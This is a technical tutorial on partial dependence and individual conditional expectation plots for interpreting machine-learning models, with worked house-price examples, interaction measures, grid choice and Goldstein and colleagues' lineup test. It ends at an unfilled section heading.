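# Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots: What They Show, What They Assume and What They Cost

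## Fitted models, features and model evaluations

A partial dependence plot shows how a machine-learning model's average prediction changes as one or two of its inputs change. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot splits that average into a separate curve for each row of data, such as a patient or a house. Both plots describe an already trained model and need nothing from it except its predictions, so they work the same way on a neural network as on a simple formula.

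Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in *Greedy function approximation* (2001), a paper mostly about boosting, which builds a predictor by adding up many small decision trees. He wanted a way to see what such a predictor had learned. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) introduced ICE plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, arguing that Friedman's average can hide very different behaviour in different rows. Their first preprint appeared in 2013 and the journal version in 2015.

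Researchers still use both plots widely. For *What does a good day look like?*, the psychologists Folk, Henninger and Dunn (2026) trained a model on American time-use diaries to predict whether people would rate a day as better than typical. They read the curves as showing that socializing adds little beyond two hours, and that work makes no difference up to six hours but sharply lowers the chance of a good day after that. For *Inferring Factor Importance with Explainable AI Model for Macrophage Immune Cell Polarization*, Pateras, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a simulation of macrophages, immune cells that can switch between driving inflammation and repairing tissue. Their plots, together with a third method, suggested that inflammatory signals have to build up to a threshold before the network's prediction for one key protein, STAT1, rises steeply.

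### The model as a function

A fitted model is a function. It takes a row of values that describe one case and returns a prediction. Suppose an estate agent wants to predict house prices from two features, floor area in square metres and age in years. After training on past sales, the model might be

f(area, age) = 40,000 + 2,000 × area − 1,000 × age

so an 80-square-metre house that is 30 years old gets a prediction of 40,000 + 160,000 − 30,000 = 170,000 dollars. Training means choosing the three numbers so that the predictions fall close to the prices in the records. Once the learning algorithm has chosen them, f stays as it is, and the plots describe f, mistakes included.

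The −1,000 fully describes the effect of age in this model, so no plot is needed. Larger formulas are harder to interpret. A small neural network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output has 11,301 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and no single one gives the effect of age. Age enters the first layer through 100 weights, each unit combines it with the other nine features, and the second layer combines the results. (Clinical deep-learning systems can have millions of parameters, as Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues note in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026).) A boosted model is also hard to interpret, although each tree is only a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the house is older than 25 years, that ends in a number. A model of 500 trees with six end points each contains 2,500 questions, and a question about age in one tree may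 apply only to houses that an earlier question has sorted as large. Someone could read every question and still not know whether the model predicts lower prices for older houses.

The obvious alternative is to draw the function, which works as a curve for one input and as a surface or contour map for two. A page has too few dimensions to show more inputs this way. The documentation for scikit-learn, a Python library that draws both kinds of plot, recommends plotting one or two features at a time because of the limits of human perception. With d = 10 features, one could fix nine and plot the prediction against the tenth, but using five values for each fixed feature would produce 5⁹, or 1,953,125, separate curves.

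The feature of interest, x_S, is the one on the horizontal axis (occasionally a pair of features). The complement features, x_C, are all the others. The prediction for a row is f(x_S, x_C), and each of the two million curves shows how f changes as x_S varies and x_C stays fixed.

### Additive models and interactions

How much trouble two million curves cause depends on whether they look alike. They do if the model has the form

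f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) + h(x_C)

for some functions g and h. Such a model is additive in x_S. Changing the complement features then slides the curve up or down and leaves its shape alone, so a single curve tells the reader everything about how the prediction responds to x_S. The house formula above is additive, with g(age) = −1,000 × age.

An interaction is a failure of additivity: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Take two values a and b of the feature of interest and two settings c and c′ of the complement features. The model has an interaction if, for some choice of these,

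[f(b, c′) − f(a, c′)] − [f(b, c) − f(a, c)] ≠ 0.

Each bracket is the change in the prediction when the feature of interest goes from a to b, and the formula compares that change in two different settings. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition, 2025) has a pair of tiny models, in the chapter *Feature Interaction*, that make the arithmetic easy:

| Location | Size | Predicted price, model 1 | Predicted price, model 2 |
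|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

In model 1, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location, so the difference between the two brackets is zero. In model 2, a big house costs 200,000 more than a small one in a good location and 100,000 more in a bad one, so the formula gives 100,000, which is the bonus for a house that is both big and in a good location.

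Whether a model has an interaction can depend on the scale of the prediction. A model that multiplies a house's floor area by its district's price per square metre has an interaction when it predicts the price in dollars, because an extra square metre adds more to the price in an expensive district. If the model predicts the logarithm of the house's price instead, the product becomes a sum and there is no interaction.

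Friedman wrote a function of many features as a sum of one-feature terms, then corrections for pairs of features, then for triples, and so on. How many of these terms a good model needs is an empirical question. A tree with J end points can combine at most J − 1 features, so a model built from two-end-point trees is purely additive, and comparing the accuracy of different tree sizes is a rough test for interactions. On 100 artificial problems, additive models were the most accurate of five tree sizes on only eight. Their errors averaged 23.2% above those of the best size for each problem, against 2.4% for trees with six end points, even though Friedman had tilted the problems towards low-order interactions. On 13,317 garnets, where the task was to estimate titanium from the other chemistry and the geological setting, the additive model's error was 58% of that of the best constant guess, against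 48% with six end points. Friedman also remarked that additive models alone often do well, and the garnet one was considerably better than a constant guess. Still, it is reasonable to expect some interactions in an unfamiliar model.

### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

Once the curves differ in shape, any summary of them has to settle how much weight each one gets. That depends on how often each combination of features occurs. Suppose a town has 100 houses:

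| | New | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 m²) | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Large (120 m²) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The joint distribution is the share of houses in each of the four inner cells, such as the 10% that are small and new and the 40% that are large and new. The marginal distribution of size ignores age. It is 40% small and 60% large, as shown by the totals in the margin of the table. The conditional distribution of size given age is the share of small and large houses within one age column. New houses are 20% small and 80% large, and old houses are 60% small and 40% large.

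The choice of distribution affects the average. The mean floor area is 96 square metres under the marginal distribution, 108 among new houses and 84 among old ones, and each figure correctly answers a different question. The three would be equal if size and age were independent, that is, if each inner cell were the product of its two totals. Independence would put 40% × 50% = 20% of the houses in the small-and-new cell, but the town has only 10% there. Partial dependence averages over the marginal distribution of the complement features. Friedman chose this deliberately, but it becomes awkward when features are as strongly related as they are here.

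### Averages from a sample

For the town, one can count every house. Usually nobody knows the full distribution, and the complement features may take more combinations than anyone could list. What the analyst has is a sample of n rows, the background data, and the remedy is to average over those rows instead. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and its accuracy follows a simple rule. If the individual values have standard deviation σ and the rows are independent draws, the average of n of them typically misses the true mean by about

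σ / √n.

If predicted house prices in a city have a standard deviation of 60,000 dollars, an average over 100 houses is typically off by about 6,000 dollars, over 400 houses by 3,000, and over 10,000 houses by 600. Halving the error takes four times as many rows. The first few hundred rows therefore provide most of the accuracy, and a large data set often has more rows than are needed to estimate an average.

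The formula does not depend on the number of features, d, so an average over rows with 500 features is as accurate as one over the same number of rows with five, if the predictions vary equally. The formula also does not measure the quality of f, so a million background rows can give a very precise estimate of a bad model's average prediction.

### Counting model evaluations

All of these are averages of predictions, which take time to compute. One model evaluation is one prediction for one input row. Software usually accepts many rows in a single call, but a call with 1,000 rows still counts as 1,000 evaluations. This count separates the number of predictions, which depends on the method, from the time each one takes, which may be a microsecond for a linear formula and much longer for a large neural network.

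A single plot can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Folk and colleagues computed what their model would predict for each person if that person had spent 0, 15, 30 and so on up to 960 minutes on some activity. That makes 65 values for each of 9,286 people in the 2013 survey, or 603,590 evaluations per activity, and they had over a hundred activities to choose from. *Vibration Characteristics of Alumina–Steel Axially Functionally Graded Fluid-Conveying Pipes*, an engineering study from the same year, set an input to 60 values and averaged over at most 800 background rows at each, so no curve took more than 48,000 evaluations.

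Five symbols are enough to write down such counts:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | number of input features | 2 in the house formula |
| k | number of grid points, the values at which the analyst sets the feature of interest | 65 in the time-use study |
| n | number of background rows | 9,286 in the time-use study |
| T | number of stochastic forward passes | 50 repeated predictions for the same row |
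| M | number of retrained models | 10 models from 10 random seeds |

The last two have to do with uncertainty. Some neural networks make part of their computation random, for instance by switching off a random set of units each time, so that repeated predictions for the same house come out slightly different. Each repetition is a stochastic forward pass, and the spread over T of them is a measure of how unsure the network is. Retraining is a separate matter: the same algorithm, run again on other data or from another random seed, produces a somewhat different f, and M is the number of such models. (Friedman's letters differ: in *Greedy function approximation* n counts the inputs, N the rows and M the trees.)

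### The model and the world

A curve from a fitted model can be used to answer two questions, which are easy to confuse. The first is how the model responds, such as what f returns when age goes from 10 to 40 and nothing else changes. Anyone with access to f can compute this exactly. The second is how the world behaves, such as whether a house would really lose value as it got older. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* explains that changing an input and watching the output reveals what causes the model's prediction to change, which may differ from what causes the outcome to change in the world.

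In the time-use study's curves, for example, any amount of relaxing lowers the predicted chance of a good day. This is a reliable description of the model, but Folk and colleagues warn against taking it as advice, since people probably relax more when they already feel low. The model was also only moderately accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 62 to 63% where chance gives 50%, so there was a good deal about days that it had not learned.

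A plot can usefully show what a model has learned even when the model is wrong about the world. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a medical risk model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma patients in the records had done well because doctors treated them aggressively. A plot of the model's predictions with and without asthma would show this mistake, and a doctor who saw it would know not to let the model decide whom to send home.

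## The partial dependence function

When the curves for different rows differ in shape, one way to get a single curve is to average them. Partial dependence does this separately at each value of the feature of interest. The analyst picks a value x_S, gives it to every row, and averages the model's predictions while the complement features keep the values they have in the data. As a formula,

PD_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C.

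The capital letter in X_C means that the complement features are random, and p(x_C) is their marginal distribution. In the town of 100 houses, the partial dependence at 120 square metres therefore averages over 50 new and 50 old houses, although of the 60 houses that really are that large only 20 are old. (Averaging over the ages of the large houses alone would use the conditional distribution, a choice with problems of its own that come up later.)

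The estimate replaces the integral with an average over the n background rows:

PD_S(x_S) ≈ (1/n) × [f(x_S, x_C⁽¹⁾) + f(x_S, x_C⁽²⁾) + … + f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁿ⁾)],

where x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the complement features of row i. Each row contributes all its complement values together, so a house's age stays with its own location and garden. Only the link between the feature of interest and the rest is broken.

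The procedure is a short loop, which Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, write out roughly as follows:

1. Choose k grid values for the feature of interest.
2. Copy the background data and overwrite the feature of interest with the first grid value in every row.
3. Run the model on the copy.
4. Average the n predictions. This gives the height of the curve at that grid value.
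5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other grid values and plot the k averages.

Take a model that predicts house prices in thousands of dollars as f = 3·area − 0.5·age, with four background houses aged 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a grid of 50, 100 and 150 square metres. This takes 3 × 4 = 12 model evaluations:

| Area set to | Age 10 | Age 20 | Age 30 | Age 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 145 | 140 | 135 | 130 | 137.5 |
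| 100 | 295 | 290 | 285 | 280 | 287.5 |
| 150 | 445 | 440 | 435 | 430 | 437.5 |

Step 2 overwrites the four houses' own floor areas, so they don't affect the calculation. The average rises by 150 for every 50 square metres, or 3 per square metre, which is the coefficient of area in the formula.

### Additive and multiplicative models

The slope comes out exactly right because the model is additive. If f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) + h(x_C), then

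PD_S(x_S) = E[g(x_S) + h(X_C)] = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)].

The term g(x_S) is the same in every row, so averaging does not change it. Averaging reduces the other term, h, to a single number (−12.5 in the example, from a mean age of 25), which only moves the curve up or down. That number has no meaning on its own, since adding 10 to g and subtracting 10 from h would not change any prediction. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, therefore shifts every curve so that its average over the data is zero. Many published plots do the same, and a negative value on the vertical axis then means "below the average prediction".

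Suppose instead that the model is multiplicative, f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) × h(x_C). Then

PD_S(x_S) = g(x_S) × E[h(X_C)],

and the curve has the shape of g, stretched or squashed by a constant factor. If a model multiplies floor area by the district's price per square metre, and four background houses stand in districts at 2,000, 2,500, 3,500 and 4,000 dollars, the partial dependence on area is a straight line with slope 3,000. It is right that the line is straight and passes through zero, but none of the four houses gains 3,000 dollars per square metre. The recovery also needs an average factor that is not zero, because otherwise the effects cancel and the curve is flat. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) extends the result to a product of any number of one-feature functions. Each feature's curve is its own factor times a constant, so multiplying all the curves together gives back the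 whole product up to one overall scale.

The feature of interest can also be a pair. A standard test function for regression methods, on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, is

f = 10·sin(π·x₀·x₁) + 20·(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10·x₃ + 5·x₄.

Here x₀ and x₁ interact only with each other, so the partial dependence on the pair is 10·sin(π·x₀·x₁) plus the average of the remaining terms, which is 20/12 + 5 + 2.5, or about 9.17. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use this property to train neural networks. When the form of one component is already known, they penalise the network during training for any gap between its partial dependence and that form. On the test function, networks trained with the penalty predicted better than those trained without it at all three sample sizes tried (300, 150 and 50).

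### How strong an interaction is too strong

Few fitted models are exactly additive or exactly multiplicative. For the general case, Friedman fixes the complement features at particular values, which leaves a function of x_S alone. The form of this function usually depends on the values chosen. He writes that if this dependence is "not too strong", the average of these functions can be a useful summary, but he gives no numerical threshold.

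The condition concerns interactions in the model f, not correlations between features. Even if area and age were closely correlated in the background data, the twelve evaluations above would still give a slope of exactly 3.

The condition starts to fail in the second house-price model from the previous section, where size adds 200,000 in a good location and 100,000 in a bad one. If half the background houses have good locations, the partial dependence rises by 150,000 from small to big. If nine in ten do, it rises by 190,000, even though the model is the same. Friedman's 2024 paper calls the result a "nominal" dependence because it mixes the properties of the function with those of the data. In an additive model, the mix of locations would not affect the rise.

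One can measure how much a set of one-feature curves leaves out by adding them up and comparing the sum with the model. Suppose good and bad locations are equally common, big and small houses too, and the two features are independent. The average prediction is 250,000. The size curve adds 75,000 for a big house and subtracts 75,000 for a small one, and the location curve adds or subtracts 50,000:

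| House | Model's prediction | Average plus both curves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, big | 400,000 | 375,000 | 25,000 |
| good, small | 200,000 | 225,000 | −25,000 |
| bad, big | 250,000 | 275,000 | −25,000 |
| bad, small | 150,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 |

The sum of the one-feature curves reproduces about 93% of the variance of the predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that no other sum of one-feature functions could do better, as long as the features are independent. Under independence, the partial dependence at a value equals the average prediction among the rows that have that value. The model then splits into a constant, the one-feature curves and the interactions, and the interactions are uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. Changing the curves therefore cannot capture any part of the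 interactions. The remaining 7% comes from these interactions, and one-feature plots omit it. The proof does not carry over to dependent features, which most real data sets have.

Friedman proposed two checks. The first is to compute the partial dependence on x_S and on x_C separately, then compare their sum or product with the model's predictions over the training data. The second is to draw the curves for a few randomly chosen background rows and see how far they differ from the average. This second check is close to the ICE plot that Goldstein and colleagues introduced later.

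### Plotting two features at once

The differences of 25,000 in the table are the interaction between size and location. A two-way partial dependence plot, which has both features on its axes, would show them. To make one, the analyst sets the two features to each combination of values on a grid, averages the model's predictions over the other features, and draws the result as a surface, a contour map or a heatmap. For one numerical and one categorical feature, a row of ordinary curves, one per category, is easier to read.

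If two features do not interact with each other, their two-way plot is the sum of their one-way curves, after shifting all of them to average zero. This holds even if each of them interacts with some third feature. The difference

I(x_j, x_k) = PD(x_j, x_k) − PD(x_j) − PD(x_k)

therefore isolates the interaction. For a big house in a good location it is 150,000 − 75,000 − 50,000 = 25,000, as in the table.

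Friedman also used partial dependence plots on real data from 13,317 garnets. The additive model's larger errors had shown that predicting titanium required interactions, but not which features interacted. Gallium and zirconium influenced the predictions most, followed by manganese oxide, and he drew one-way plots for these three and two-way plots for the three pairs. The gallium-zirconium plot showed a strong interaction. When either element was at its lowest, the other made very little difference to the predicted titanium, and its effect grew as the first increased. A reader who saw only the one-way curves might conclude that zirconium always affects the prediction, when it barely matters in a garnet with hardly any gallium. The plot of manganese oxide and zirconium showed a weaker interaction.

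Two-way plots average over all the other features, so they can hide interactions between the plotted pair and a third feature. *Function Trees* uses a simulated function that contains the term 15·(x₄ + 0.4)·(x₅ − 0.6)·(x₆ + 0.2), with all three inputs centred on zero. In a two-way plot of x₄ and x₅, the last factor averages out to 0.2, so the interaction appears with a coefficient of 3. The coefficient is 18 in rows where x₆ is 1 and −12 in rows where x₆ is −1. Friedman advises grouping together influential features that have complicated interactions with each other, although a two-way plot has room for only two.

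### Fixing the other features at their means

A faster way to get a curve is to set every complement feature to its mean or median and run the model once for each grid value. In the example, this would take three evaluations instead of twelve. The R package plotmo does this by default, using medians from the training data, according to *plotmo notes*. Plotmo's author, Stephen Milborrow, calls the result "a poor man's partial dependence plot", a phrase quoted in the article on the R package *pdp*.

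For an additive model the two kinds of curve have the same shape. Fixing gives g(x_S) + h(mean of X_C), averaging gives g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)], and the difference is a vertical shift. With interactions, the shapes or slopes can differ a good deal. Suppose buyers pay a premium per square metre for new houses and for period houses, and less for those in between, so that the model is

f = 2·area + 0.01·area·(age − 25)².

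The four background houses have a mean and median age of 25. Fixing age at 25 makes the second term zero, so the curve is 2·area. The partial dependence function instead averages (age − 25)² over the four houses, which gives (225 + 25 + 25 + 225)/4 = 125, so the function is 3.25·area. The four houses have slopes of 4.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 4.25. The fixed curve's slope of 2 is lower than all of these because no house in the data is 25 years old. The fixed curve correctly describes how the model treats one imaginary house, but with many features that house can be quite unlike any real one.

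Categorical features make this worse because they have no mean or median. The help page *plotmo.Rd* explains that the package instead uses the first category on the list, which may be rare. The package also has an option that averages properly.

### Curves and importance scores

An importance score summarizes a feature's influence in one number. Friedman's score for tree models adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the squared error, and he used it to choose which garnet features to plot. In a small simulation, he gave ten features the true coefficients −1, 2, −3 and so on up to 10, and scaled the scores so that the strongest feature had 100. The scores ranked the features correctly in all ten runs and were close to proportional to the size of the coefficients, averaging 51.7 for −5 and 13.0 for −1. But they don't show which coefficients are negative, and they wouldn't show a bend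 or jump in a feature's effect. Partial dependence plots would show the signs, with five of the ten lines sloping down.

Greenwell and colleagues score a feature's importance by the standard deviation of its partial dependence curve's heights over the grid, so a flat curve scores zero. In the worked example, the area curve has heights of 137.5, 287.5 and 437.5 and scores 150. The age curve, on a grid of 10, 20, 30 and 40, scores about 6.5. The scores depend on the grid, and with areas of 90, 100 and 110 the same model would give area a score of only 30. Averaging can also hide a feature's effect, so a low score does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

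### What users read off a curve

The direction of a relationship is the easiest thing to read from a partial dependence plot. In scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, a worked example on bike hire, predicted rentals rise with temperature and fall with humidity and wind speed. The example trains a neural network and a set of boosted trees on one year of data, and they explain 61% and 62% of the variance in the next. The models agree on all three directions, but the network's curves are much smoother. Small steps in a tree model's curve may therefore come from the way trees make predictions, and it would be rash to interpret each one. The page also recommends checking a model's accuracy on new data first, because there is little point in explaining a model that predicts badly.

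Users also look for thresholds, where the prediction starts to change, such as the six hours of work in the time-use study. Saturation is the opposite pattern, where the prediction stops changing. When Greenwell and colleagues fitted boosted trees to house sales in Ames, Iowa, the predicted price rose with living area up to a certain size and then levelled off.

The plot can also show breaks of monotonicity, where a rising curve turns down or a falling one turns up. Bike rentals peak twice a day, near 7 am and 6 pm. Friedman modelled income from 9,409 questionnaires filled out by shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the income curve rose with age to a maximum at 45–54 and then fell. Larger trees hardly improved on an additive model, so he plotted the additive one, and its curves describe that model completely. An unexpected reversal can also be a sign of a problem. If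 a lender's model predicts lower risk as debts grow over a short range, the lender should find out why before using it.

Software often gives each partial dependence plot its own vertical scale, so a steep-looking curve can cover a smaller range of predictions than a gentle one beside it. The curve also looks equally solid whether thousands of rows or only three have feature values near a given point. To show where the data are, Friedman put small marks along the bottom of his plots at the feature's deciles, the nine values that divide the rows into ten equal groups.

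### Choosing the grid

The curve between two grid points is a guess, usually a straight line that the plotting software draws. Suppose the house model also added 60,000 dollars to any house between 110 and 130 square metres. The twelve evaluations, at 50, 100 and 150 square metres, would not change, so the plot would show the same straight line.

*WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives two examples of patterns that a grid can miss. A model of television ratings may have learned that viewing jumps between 11:30 and 13:00, but a grid with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 has none in that interval. A fraud model may have learned to assign a higher risk to users who leave their salary at a form's default of 60,000. This creates a spike at a single value, which even 1,000 grid points might miss.

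Most software spaces the points evenly or puts them at quantiles, such as the deciles, which are closer together where there are more data. Greenwell and colleagues suggest deciles as a quick approximation for large data sets. In the salary example, quantiles would sometimes include the default of 60,000. If more than a tenth of users leave the default in place, at least one decile must be exactly 60,000. If only 2% do, the deciles may miss it, but the 99 percentiles cannot. Even then, the plot joins the point to its neighbours with sloping lines, so a spike at one value looks like a gradual rise and fall. The lunchtime jump would show up on a finer grid, with a point every half hour.

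A model built from decision trees changes its prediction only when a feature crosses one of the thresholds in its splits. The partial dependence is therefore constant between consecutive thresholds, and one evaluation point per threshold is enough to draw the whole curve. Wettenstein and colleagues call the result a full partial dependence plot. They compared it with ordinary plots for the transaction amount in a model of payment fraud, using 5, 20 and 100 evenly spaced points. The ordinary plots improved with more points, but even the one with 100 put jumps in the wrong places. The full plot placed every jump exactly with only 66 points, one for each threshold on the transaction amount. Some ensembles have thousands of thresholds per feature, and a full plot is then practical only with a fast algorithm.

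*mlr Tutorial* (2016), the guide to an R package for machine learning, warns that a curve can look continuous when the underlying function has jumps, because the grid leaves out the points where they occur. For trees, a step plot drawn at the split thresholds avoids this. A neural network has no splits, so the practical check is to redraw the curve on a finer grid, at least around its bends, and see whether anything new appears. Each extra grid point requires another n model evaluations.

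## Individual conditional expectation curves and the interactions an average hides

At every grid point, the partial dependence procedure computes n predictions and keeps only their average. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot keeps them all. For background row i, the ICE curve is

ICE_i(x_S) = f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾),

the model's prediction for that row as its feature of interest moves along the grid and its complement features stay at their recorded values. Averaging the n curves gives back the partial dependence,

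PD_S(x_S) ≈ (1/n) × [ICE_1(x_S) + ICE_2(x_S) + … + ICE_n(x_S)],

so both plots need the same n × k model evaluations. The table of twelve house-price predictions in the previous section already contains four ICE curves, one in each age column.

The word "conditional", which is easy to misread, means that the row's other features stay fixed. The ICE curve of a 30-year-old house keeps the age at 30 as size goes from 60 to 120 square metres, however rare large old houses are in the town. It does not use the conditional distribution of age given size. "Expectation" refers to the prediction, which estimates the average outcome for cases with exactly those features.

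One point on each curve corresponds to a real case, where the feature of interest has the row's own value. Goldstein and colleagues mark that point with a dot. The rest of the curve is hypothetical and can run through combinations of feature values that no training row has.

### Curves that cancel out

The best-known demonstration of what the average can hide is a simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. They drew 1,000 rows from

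Y = 0.2·x₁ − 5·x₂ + 10·x₂·1(x₃ ≥ 0) + noise,

where the three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 1(x₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 if x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. When x₃ is negative the last term disappears, and Y falls by 5 for each unit of x₂. When x₃ is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = 5. Here are the curves for four rows, computed from the formula without the noise:

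| x₂ set to | x₁ = 0.5, x₃ = −0.6 | x₁ = −0.5, x₃ = −0.2 | x₁ = 0.5, x₃ = 0.3 | x₁ = −0.5, x₃ = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | −4.9 | −5.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.9 | −5.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0 |

The same happens with the full distribution. Half of all rows have x₃ ≥ 0, so

PD(x₂) = 0.2 × 0 − 5·x₂ + 10·x₂ × ½ = 0.

Goldstein and colleagues trained boosted trees on the simulated rows. Moving x₂ from one end of its range to the other changes every prediction by about 10, but the partial dependence plot for x₂ is almost flat, so someone who saw only that plot would conclude that the model ignores x₂. The ICE plot shows two bundles of lines, one rising and one falling.

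The flat line is partly an accident of the background data. If a share p of the rows has x₃ ≥ 0, the slope of the partial dependence is −5 + 10p, which is 1 for a share of 60% and 4 for a share of 90%. Each row's own slope is still either −5 or 5. The slopes cancel exactly only in a balanced design. More often, the average has the right sign but too gentle a slope.

### What parallel curves mean

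The curves of an additive model differ only by a vertical shift, so they are parallel. Conversely, if the curve for every possible c is parallel to the curve for one reference setting c₀, then f(x_S, c) − f(x_S, c₀) is a function h(c) that does not depend on x_S. The model is therefore additive, with f(x_S, c) = f(x_S, c₀) + h(c). It follows that two curves that are not parallel prove that the fitted model has an interaction. Parallel curves rule out an interaction only for the rows and grid values in the plot.

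Goldstein and colleagues simulated Y = x₁² + x₂ + noise, which has no interaction between the two features, and fitted a model that could include one. The ICE curves for x₁ were a stack of nearly identical parabolas, so the model had learned almost no interaction. A partial dependence plot could not have shown this, because the average would have been much the same parabola even if the individual curves had varied a lot around it.

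Some non-parallel curves make the average more misleading than others. In the model that multiplies floor area by the district's price per square metre, the curves fan out but all rise, so the average has the right direction, and taking the logarithm of the price makes them parallel. In the x₂ example, the curves for half the rows slope in the opposite direction from the rest, and rescaling the prediction cannot fix this.

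### Centred and derivative curves

ICE curves usually start at different heights because the rows differ in their other features, and these differences in height can hide the differences in shape. Goldstein and colleagues had this problem with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted the median home price in Boston census tracts. The partial dependence on the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline, and the ICE curves were stacked so densely that it was hard to see any pattern.

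The centred ICE plot removes the differences in height. The analyst picks a reference value x* and subtracts each curve's own height there:

centred ICE_i(x_S) = f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x*, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾).

The centred curves all meet at zero at x*, and each curve's height elsewhere is the change in the prediction from its value at x*. The curves for the Boston tracts spread out in both directions because greater age raised the predicted price in some tracts and lowered it in others. These differences added up to about 14% of the range of prices in the data.

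The choice of x* changes where the curves appear far apart. In the simulation above, as x₃ crosses zero, the prediction for a row with x₂ = 0.8 jumps up by 8 and the prediction for a row with x₂ = −0.8 drops by 8. If x* = −1, the two curves coincide on the left and are 16 apart on the right. If x* = 1, they are 16 apart on the left and coincide on the right. The interaction is at zero, where the curves jump, but someone who looked for it where the curves are far apart would place it on the right in the first plot and on the left in the second. The spread at any point only measures how differently the rows' predictions have changed between x* and that point.

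Goldstein and colleagues find the plot easiest to read with the feature's minimum or maximum as x*. But data are often thin at the extremes, and an erratic prediction at x* shifts that row's whole curve. Some of the methods below instead subtract each curve's mean over the grid. In the example, the two curves are then 8 apart on both sides and cross at zero.

The derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve, so it needs no reference point. For an additive model the slope is g′(x_S) in every row, so all the lines coincide. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value, which shows where in the feature's range the interactions occur. In the Boston model, the slopes were close to zero in all tracts up to an age of about 60, and above that age some were positive and others negative. In the simulation, the slopes differed only where x₃ was between about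 −0.025 and 0.025. A tree model's predictions change in steps, so the raw slope is zero almost everywhere and the derivative plot depends on how the software smooths the steps.

### Treatment in a depression trial

Goldstein and colleagues give a real example from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. They used data from the 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy, a form of one-to-one counselling, or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was each patient's score after 15 weeks on the Hamilton scale, where lower scores mean less depression. There were 37 other features, such as age, income and earlier medication. A conventional analysis, which assumed the same treatment effect for everyone, had found no statistically significant difference between the two treatments.

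Goldstein and colleagues fitted Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that is called "additive" because it sums many small trees, though it can still contain interactions. The feature of interest has only two values, therapy and drug, so each ICE curve is a line between two points, and the plot needs 312 model evaluations.

The partial dependence was flat, in line with the conventional analysis. But the individual lines crossed, and after centring they ended between 3 points below zero and 3 points above. That spread is almost 20% of the range of scores in the data, and the paper describes it as highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results on cognitive therapy for married patients and on paroxetine for unmarried ones.

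These are differences between predictions, and the model explained only about 40% of the variance in its own training patients' scores. With 156 patients and 38 features, a flexible method can easily find patterns in noise. Whether any patient would really do better on the other treatment is also a causal question, which predictions alone cannot settle. One would first want to know whether the crossing lines reflect anything in the data.

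### Picking the real plot out of a lineup

The lineup test addresses this. The idea, which Goldstein and colleagues take from earlier work on statistical graphics, is to hide the real plot among plots made from data that have no interaction, and to ask someone to find the odd one out. Their version has six steps:

1. Fit an additive model g(x_S) + h(x_C) to the data by backfitting, which means adjusting g and h in turn, each to what the other leaves unexplained. Keep the residuals, the differences between the real outcomes and the fitted values.
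2. Create artificial outcomes by adding scrambled residuals to the fitted values. These outcomes have no interaction between x_S and the other features, by construction.
3. Train the original learning algorithm on the artificial outcomes.
4. Draw the ICE plot of the resulting model. Any crossing curves in it come from noise and from the habits of the algorithm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 19 such plots, and put the real one among them at a random position.
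6. Ask a viewer to pick the plot that looks different.

If the real data had no interaction either, the real plot would be one more of the same kind, and the viewer would pick it with probability 1 in 20. A correct pick is therefore evidence against additivity at the 5% level. The viewer doesn't need to know what kind of difference to look for.

In the depression trial, the real plot was clearly identifiable, and Goldstein and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the treatment effect is additive. In a second test, a small neural network predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from chemical measurements. The partial dependence on pH was a rising line, although for many wines with little alcohol the predicted score fell as pH rose. The differences came to roughly 40% of the range of scores, twice as much as in the depression trial, yet in the lineup the real plot was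 easy to confuse with one of the 19 artificial ones. The size of the spread in an ICE plot is a poor guide to whether the interaction is real, because some algorithms produce a large spread from additive data.

A correct pick supports only the conclusion that the feature interacts with something in the process that produced the data. It does not show that marital status is the other feature in the interaction, or that the difference is 3 points for anyone. The conclusion also depends on how well the additive model in step 1 fits. The viewer should not have seen the real plot before, but the paper shows it to readers a few pages earlier. The test also requires 19 extra rounds of training, each followed by a full ICE plot.

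### Finding the partner feature

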